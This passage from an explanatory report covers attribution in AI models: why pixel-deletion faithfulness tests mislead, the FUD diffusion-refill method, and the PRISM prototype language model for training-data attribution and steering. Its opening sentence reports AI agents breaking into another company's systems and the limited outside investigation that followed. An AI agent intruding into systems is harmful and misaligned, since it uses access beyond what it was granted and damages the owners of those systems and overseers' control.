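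Outside investigators often can't choose what access they get. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the only external investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers were limited to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved.

### Deleting pixels can add evidence

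When nobody has planted a source, researchers often check an attribution by deleting the parts of the input that it ranks highest. If the model's confidence falls quickly, they count the attribution as faithful. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) explains why this test can mislead.

Deleting a pixel usually means setting it to zero, which makes it black. Suppose a classifier distinguishes black cats from white cats, and an attribution correctly marks the fur of a black cat as important. Blacking out that fur doesn't remove the evidence for a black cat, and may add to it. The model's confidence could rise, and the test would count a correct attribution as a failure.

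Blacking out half the pixels in a picture removes information, but it also makes the picture unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's confidence may fall because the picture is strange, not because the missing pixels mattered. This is an identifiability problem. Either cause could produce the same fall in confidence, so measuring the fall more precisely wouldn't show researchers which one was responsible.

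Zhu and colleagues propose refilling the deleted areas with realistic content. Their method, FUD, works as follows:

1. Keep the pixels under test and replace the others with random noise.
2. Use a diffusion model to turn the noise gradually into a realistic picture around the pixels that remain.
3. After about the first 5 per cent of the steps, also push the new content away from the class that the classifier originally predicted.

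Without the push, a diffusion model that saw a cat's ears might simply draw the cat's face back in. The push starts late because the classifier's responses to a noisy picture mean little. Apart from some added randomness, each later step moves the refilled pixels in the direction

∇ log *P*(*x*) − ∇ log *P*(*y* | *x*)

where *P*(*x*) is how likely the picture *x* is among real pictures, and *P*(*y* | *x*) is the classifier's probability for the original class *y*.

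FUD avoids the black-cat problem, but its result still depends on what replaces the missing part, as with the methods for filling in absent features. If FUD steers the replacement away from "black cat", it may produce something that looks like a white cat, so confidence could fall because of what the method added. Zhu and colleagues show that FUD gives different assessments of attribution methods than the older tests do and produces more realistic pictures. A planted source would be a more direct check on which assessments are right.

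### Building a model that can be traced

Developers could design models that keep a record of what they use, instead of looking for better ways to trace existing models. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a design called PRISM, which sends most of each prediction through *prototypes*. A prototype is a list of numbers that represents a recurring kind of context in the training text.

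At each position, an ordinary language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, *z*, from which it calculates a score for every possible next token. PRISM adds a step in between. It compares *z* with its prototypes, keeps the most similar ones, and adds them up to approximate *z*. The largest version keeps 32 out of 16,384. Whatever they fail to capture is the residual, *r*. The scores are then

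scores = *Wr* + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub>(*Wp*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is a prototype, *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is how strongly it is active, and *W* converts lists of numbers into token scores. Anyone can read off how much each prototype added to the score of each token.

During training, PRISM pulls each prototype towards contexts from real text, so each one ends up near similar training passages. A small version trained on children's stories was given the prompt "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little". One prototype mainly supported "bit", as in "a little bit". Another supported "love", "care" and "effort", and its neighbouring passages were about those things.

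The table compares PRISM with a standard model of the same design, each with about 1.6 billion weights and trained on 10 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Accuracy is the average over seven standard tests.

| Training text | Measure | Standard model | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Perplexity | 15.24 | 15.96 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Accuracy | 48.9% | 49.0% |
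| Nemotron-CC | Perplexity | 15.50 | 17.90 |
| Nemotron-CC | Accuracy | 49.7% | 47.3% |

The prototypes add only 1.7 per cent more weights, and training runs at 97.3 per cent of the normal speed. But on Nemotron-CC, PRISM needed 50 billion training tokens to match the quality the standard model reached with 10 billion.

In return, PRISM can speed up attribution by storing a short record of which prototypes each training token used. On a small model, this made influence scores about 470 times faster to compute than with a standard method. Using these records recovered roughly 80 per cent of the training sequences that the full prototype calculation put in its top 5 per cent. Faster scores aren't necessarily correct, though. Ley and colleagues compared them with another influence method, which they acknowledge isn't ground truth.

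Prototypes also let developers change what a model writes. The researchers found 86 prototypes associated with sexual content and suppressed them while the model wrote. The average score for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the quality of the writing hardly changed. But they subtracted five times each prototype's contribution, which reverses its effect instead of just removing it. The result therefore shows that prototypes can control such content, but it doesn't show that these 86 had been responsible for all of it.

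Much of the path from training data to output remains untraced. The residual has no training passages attached, although in the small story model it matters less than the prototypes. The prototypes are at the end of the network, so they don't show how the earlier layers arrived at *z*. They also explain only single tokens, and Ley and colleagues leave open whether those explanations can be combined to identify the documents behind a whole answer.

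The neighbouring passages are also selected by similarity, so a passage may resemble the context without having been necessary for the prediction. Removing it and retraining could also change the earlier layers, including which prototypes become active. Ley and colleagues call for further retraining studies to measure this. PRISM can switch off a prototype, but it can't remove a piece of training data exactly, as a diffusion ensemble can. The passages that shaped the prototype have also shaped the rest of the network.
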